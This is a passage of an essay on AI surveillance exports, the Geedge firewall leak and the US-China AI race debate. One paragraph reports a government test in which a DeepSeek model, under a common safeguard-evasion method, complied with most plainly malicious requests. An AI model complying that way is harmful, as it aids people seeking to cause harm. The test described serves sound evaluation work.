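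Later work also found democracies adopting AI surveillance. Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, wrote that entrenched autocracies were eager users but that more open political systems were adopting the tools too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including Xinjiang's IJOP, number-plate readers in the United States and British police vans with live facial recognition. They found weak oversight and the reuse of administrative data for policing under both types of government, though in different combinations. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between the two. Because the study covered only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information existed about them, it can show that such practices occur in democracies but not how common they are.

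### Who buys, and when

A count of countries gives the same weight to a pilot project and a national network. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) counted deals instead in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They began with the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography and could confirm an AI trade deal in only 313 of them. They then searched company websites and news reports, added firms from a financial database, and had research assistants check the entries. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China sold the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

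The economists compared these sales with trade in other advanced goods, such as robotic and genomic products, among the 100 largest economies. Without this comparison, a country's purchases of Chinese surveillance software might only reflect how much it buys from China overall. The economists used a standard index of political institutions to separate mature democracies from weak democracies and autocracies.

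| Average number of deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Democracies therefore bought more surveillance AI overall, as the rival account holds, partly because they are richer. But relative to its trade in other advanced goods, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. No other exporter had as strong a tendency, and the American figure was close to zero. Corporate bans don't seem to explain the difference. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced one, and the Chinese pattern predated the first ban in 2018. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy, which fits poorly with Kratsios's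 emphasis on lending.

The timing of the purchases is more revealing. When unrest in a weak democracy or autocracy rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its chance of signing a Chinese deal that year rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in the years just before or after, none among mature democracies, and none in purchases from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. The estimates are imprecise, and the measure of unrest, which comes from news reports, includes demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. Still, the timing suggests that governments don't buy the equipment only to manage traffic. It supports Greitens's view that demand drives the trade, and Andersen's view of what some buyers want.

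It is much less certain whether the purchases then keep rulers in power. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, those that bought more from China in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the fairness of their elections and related institutions. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused this decline, and suggest that a government seeking more control may both buy the technology and weaken these institutions. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is noisier. In their study of protest within China, the same economists used the weather to separate cause from effect, but they had nothing comparable here.

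They also found that only one of 21 heavy importers went on to become a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers. Andersen would predict a gap in this direction, but if imports made no difference, chance would produce one at least as large about one time in nine. The data on deals also come largely from company announcements, so it is rarely clear whether a system worked.

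### The Geedge leak

According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*, evidence that China exported its methods of internet control, as opposed to equipment, used to be circumstantial or uncertain. That changed on 11 September 2025, when a hacktivist group released about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks and MESA, a related state laboratory. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, Geedge was founded in 2018 and drew much of its technical staff from MESA. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship. MESA belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is also the parent of the institute Andersen visited.

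Geedge sells a commercial version of that firewall. Its main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, inspects the internet traffic passing through it and filters out what the government forbids. Companion software lets security agencies search for VPN users and write new blocking rules from the results, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. Officials can also slow or cut the internet in one region and identify anonymous users from the traces they leave online, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025).

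The digital forensics laboratory InterSecLab identified contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with one other government it could not name. Kazakhstan was among the first. In Myanmar, the gateway helped the military junta enforce a ban on VPNs, The Globe and Mail reported, and private internet providers took part there and in Ethiopia.

Geedge's product is much closer to "plug and play" than cameras are. A government that buys cameras still needs databases, operators and police to act on the footage. Geedge's product collects information, analyses it and enforces the resulting decisions on the same network. Geedge employees in China manage clients' systems remotely, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), and the Jamestown Foundation notes that software updates can give clients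 features first tested inside China. The evidence is also better, since it consists of working files that the company never meant outsiders to read.

To check the leaked files against real networks, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted 6.9 million website addresses from them and tested from several countries which ones were unreachable. They found 3,131 blocked in Myanmar and 113,796 in Pakistan. However, the leak contains few of the clients' own blocking lists, and the test could not show whose equipment did the blocking. Some of the addresses came from files in the laboratory's archive that carried Geedge's code for Ethiopia, and they appear to come from taps on live networks. That fits InterSecLab's finding, reported by Global Voices, that students at the laboratory received data about clients' internet users.

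Pakistan's case supports both sides. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) found that the country's first national firewall, installed in 2018, used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. When Sandvine withdrew in 2023, the Chinese company Geedge supplied a replacement, which also used components from the American firm Niagara Networks and the French firm Thales. A separate system, built on German and Emirati technology, lets the armed forces and the intelligence service spy on more than four million people at a time. Pakistan wanted this kind of technology before Geedge arrived, and Western firms were willing to sell it. But Sandvine's withdrawal did not deprive Pakistan of a firewall, because a Chinese company could take its place.

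Little of what Geedge has sold resembles Andersen's "precog algorithms". In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) found that Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could combine people's locations, contacts and browsing into profiles and predict what "harmful" individuals would do next. In 2024 the researchers complained of a shortage of advanced chips and turned to simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein say it is unclear what the system can do now.

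The firewall also hasn't prevented serious opposition to the governments that bought it. In January 2022, protests over fuel prices spread across Kazakhstan within days, and the government shut down the internet and called in Russian-led troops. Myanmar's junta has policed VPNs while losing large areas of the country to armed groups.

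## Should democracies race China in AI? The article in the policy debate

Andersen ends his article in Tiananmen Square, hoping that "the world's most intelligent machines are made elsewhere", but he proposes no policy to bring that about. American officials and AI companies propose that democracies build the most capable AI first and deny China the chips it needs to catch up. Critics reply that this policy is based on an exaggerated view of China's strength, makes cooperation on safety harder and gives democracies an excuse for surveillance of their own.

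The article supports a race less than its last line suggests. Andersen reported that industry analysts expected the United States to keep its lead for at least another decade, but called this "cold comfort" because China was already developing and exporting surveillance tools. He also wrote that only China's citizens could stop the system, "whatever the pretensions of American policy makers". If he was right on both points, an American win would not by itself free anyone in Xinjiang.

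### The case for staying ahead

Michael Kratsios summed up the argument to Andersen by saying that Western values would be "baked into the technologies of the future" only if Western countries led in making them. This is more convincing for language models than for camera networks. A language model's developer decides which requests it refuses, and those decisions are part of the product. The buyer of a camera network decides whom to watch, whichever country made the cameras.

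Kratsios now holds a higher office than he did in 2020, as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Donovan, 2026, *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*). In July 2026 he told the House science committee that American "technological dominance cannot be taken for granted", the trade site ChinaTechNews reported in *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). He said that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI-driven research. But he does not run AI policy alone, since the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

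The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), created by a 2018 defence bill and chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a longer case for competing with China. In its final report of March 2021, the commission told Congress that "we must win the AI competition" (The Washington Times, 2021). *Final Report presents the NSCAI’s strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021) reproduces passages that call this "a values competition" and describe China's domestic use of AI as a "chilling precedent". NSCAI's *The Final Report* recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microelectronics. The commission also wanted a new White House body that would both plan for competition and look for areas of cooperation.

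Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has developed the argument furthest. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, limit its adversaries' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he explains that he fears autocrats in particular because they have always needed people to carry out their orders, people sometimes refuse, and AI could remove that limit. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the same point, saying that dependence on "human enforcers" has historically restricted the reach of authoritarian rule.

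Andersen had made a similar argument about Mao's informers, but he focused mainly on manpower rather than conscience, which is Amodei's concern. Amodei's version better explains why Yi Zeng's promise to destroy his computer might matter, and why it might stop mattering if software could do the work of engineers and police. Xinjiang fits this argument poorly, though, because the police there hired tens of thousands of assistants, so a shortage of willing people does not seem to have restrained them much.

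Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and deter distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. It thinks these measures could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its evidence but doesn't refute its argument.

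### The case against racing

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an essay in his newsletter, ChinAI. His most important objection concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also argues that China is poor at diffusion. Its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong domestic suppliers. A Chinese model as good as an American one would therefore not give China an equal advantage.

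Ding also joked about the company's short timelines, saying that transformative AI is always two years away. Progress in 2026 has weakened that joke, and there is evidence that some organisations can put new models to use quickly. With early access to one of Anthropic's models, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But a software project is much easier to change than an army, and the history Ding describes is still a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would settle the military balance.

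Ding's argument about diffusion helps least with surveillance. Chinese businesses may be slow to adopt cloud computing, but Chinese local authorities have bought surveillance equipment in bulk. Ding accepts that AI surveillance is a serious concern, but he considers it technological determinism to conclude that repression will become entrenched around the world if China keeps pace in AI. Several foreign governments faced mass protests or lost power after buying Chinese surveillance equipment, which supports his objection.

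He also doubts that the world divides into American and Chinese AI. The American company Perplexity lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Chinese companies train models on American chips. These links complicate Anthropic's picture but don't undermine its main proposal, because a policy of denying China chips depends on Chinese companies using American ones.

Each side has some evidence on safety. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly, and that China will cooperate more readily if the United States is well ahead. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one American government test that used a common method of evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for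 American models. These figures show that Chinese safeguards were weaker, but not that a larger American lead would strengthen them. Even with a larger lead, several American companies would still be racing one another.

Ding answers that tighter chip controls will damage the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, particularly if governments later need China's help to verify agreements through the chips themselves. He is less persuasive when he cites a theoretical paper to show that a large lead may not be safer, because the sentence he quotes is about adding teams to a race, not the size of the leader's lead.

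Chinese institutions have presented themselves as the side that wants to talk. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. That was only half right, because the company's paper also supports safety talks with Chinese experts. In November, Zeng made the more specific proposal that countries notify one another of serious incidents. Washington would give up little by exploring this, though it would do nothing for people under surveillance in China. The American government has been wary of international arrangements. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

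The third criticism, that the race excuses surveillance at home, is fairer as a warning about incentives than as a description of what the commission proposed. In May 2019 the commission produced a presentation on China's technology industry, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, later obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The presentation described the Chinese state's demand for surveillance as a commercial advantage and called mass surveillance a "killer application" for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. The commissioners included senior people from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could all expect to gain from more government spending on AI. However, the final report devotes a chapter to privacy and civil liberties, and it does not recommend that the United States copy China.

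### How far the article's influence can be traced

The article quickly found readers among people who promote democracy abroad. On 29 July 2020, Daniel Twining posted the article's warning about an "AI-powered authoritarian bloc". Twining was president of the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that supports democratic parties overseas. Democracy Digest, which the National Endowment for Democracy publishes, called the article "must-read" and in September ran a second notice that opened with Kratsios's line about Western values. Longform, a site that recommended magazine articles, listed the article on 31 July.

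Some of these readers made the claim stronger when they passed it on. Both of Democracy Digest's notices omitted Andersen's statement that most personal data in China had not yet been combined. The conservative site HotAir reprinted four paragraphs of the article under the headline *China is the first surveillance superpower* (2020). The blogger Low reposted the article under a headline describing China's surveillance state as "Ready For Export". None of this shows that the article changed a government's decision.

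Later texts make arguments very similar to Andersen's. The NSCAI's report appeared seven months after his article, and its *Draft Final Report* (2021) was ready in January. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI could let a regime manage with fewer willing functionaries, and Anthropic made the same point three years later. But the similarity is poor evidence that Andersen influenced these texts, because the argument was already circulating before his article. Steven Feldstein had written in *Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) that China was "driving the proliferation of AI technology to authoritarian and illiberal regimes". The NSCAI had been studying Chinese surveillance for more than a year when Andersen's article came out.

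The main American policies also predated the article. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The 28 included Xinjiang police bureaus and the companies Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Meiya Pico. Andersen names these five companies and CloudWalk as Xi's willing commercial partners. The department added CloudWalk in mid-2020, so all six were under restrictions before the article went online.

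The policy behind the chip controls predates Andersen's article. The Wire China describes the sweeping restrictions of October 2022 as the culmination of a policy "seven years in the making" and traces it to the last days of the Obama administration. Andersen himself mentions the ZTE ban. His article gave a general audience a vivid account of a danger that officials were already acting on. It may have made their policies easier to defend in public, but a few notices and reposts are not enough to measure that effect.

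### His forecasts and the position in late 2026

Unnamed industry analysts made the forecast that America would keep its lead for another decade. It has held for six years, though the lead is narrow. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Keith Krach, a former State Department official, said in August that the United States was still ahead but the gap was closing (Compton, 2026, *China narrows America’s AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint*). In May Anthropic estimated the lead at "at least several months". Sacks was arguing against heavy regulation and Anthropic for tighter chip controls, so both had a reason to stress how fragile the lead was. But in June the Chinese company Zhipu released a near-frontier model that anyone could download,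 which also suggests the gap is short.

Andersen wrote that by 2030 AI supremacy "might be within range" for China. The date was Beijing's own target, which a Belfer Center essay traces to Xi's reaction when a program from the British company DeepMind defeated the world's Go champion. The forecast looks reasonable, since a lead of some months is certainly within range, but almost any outcome short of a Chinese collapse would fit its cautious wording. His expectation that China would probably have the world's largest economy by 2030 looks worse, because at market exchange rates China's economy is still far smaller than America's.

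Andersen was most perceptive about chips, writing that China would lag in computing hardware in the near term and that Washington could still limit what China bought. Limiting those purchases has become the centre of American policy. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips would provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name scarce computing power as a main constraint.

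But Andersen also thought that custom AI chips gave China a "rare leapfrogging opportunity", because every country was making them for the first time. That has not happened. He put more weight on China's enormous data sets than the outcome justified. China has plenty of data and excellent researchers, but its companies still complain that they can't get enough chips.

Export controls on chips work only when Washington applies them, and it has done so inconsistently. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with earlier restrictions, then dropped the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on its chips. There were also ways around the rules. Federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of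 the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was legal because the rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

Washington moved to close that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, the controls can slow China's best laboratories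 considerably.

It is less clear that chip controls can do much about surveillance. The platform in Xinjiang seems to have run largely on simple rules, and police elsewhere already use cheap Chinese models to search camera footage. Export rules cannot remove those models from use. The best evidence that chip controls could limit surveillance is the chip shortage that pushed Geedge's researchers towards simpler methods. The controls might therefore delay the most ambitious systems Andersen imagined without affecting existing ones.

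### American suppliers and American data

Andersen's contrast between democracies and autocracies leaves out where much of China's equipment came from. In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published *Silicon Valley enabled brutal mass detention and surveillance in China*, in which Dake Kang and Yael Grauer used leaked documents and emails to show that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. In 2009 IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor on a national policing system. AP also traced software used by the Xinjiang police to Landasoft, a former IBM partner that had copied an IBM program for analysing suspects' connections. Most of the companies that replied to AP said they had complied with the law, including American export controls.

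These findings count against the idea that technology carries the values of the country that makes it. American firms led the market for years, and Chinese police used American products for their own purposes. The findings are compatible with export controls and may even strengthen the case for them, because selling freely did not make the police more liberal. The evidence supports a rule that bars companies from selling policing technology to any force that detains people for their religion. Such a rule would be worth having whether or not the United States was ahead in AI.

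American government data is a second complication. *American Panopticon* (*The Atlantic*, 2025), by Ian Bogost and Charlie Warzel, described the Trump administration's effort to pool records that federal agencies had kept apart, including tax, Social Security and immigration files. An executive order of March 2025 required agencies to eliminate "information silos". The separation of American records was partly deliberate, since the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what agencies may share, whereas in China, by Andersen's account, turf wars had helped to keep records apart.

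Andersen wrote that Americans were "struggling mightily" to prevent a surveillance state run jointly by government and business, but that their institutions stood "some chance of resistance". Events since 2025 support his cautious wording. Unions sued over the government's access to Social Security records, and a federal judge restricted it. The restrictions, which no Chinese court could have imposed, lasted only a few months before the Supreme Court lifted them in June 2025 while the case continued.

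Peterson had argued in a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the United States had to reduce human rights harms at home before it could offer an alternative to Chinese surveillance. Anthropic's dealings with Washington show why that matters to the argument for racing China. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then barred it from federal contracts, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes how Chinese outlets gleefully reported the company's troubles.

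In June the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models for all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied democracies, and the company had to disable both models worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). Amodei had imagined a coalition that shared the benefits of its lead, but a few American companies hold that lead, and their government can cut off its allies.
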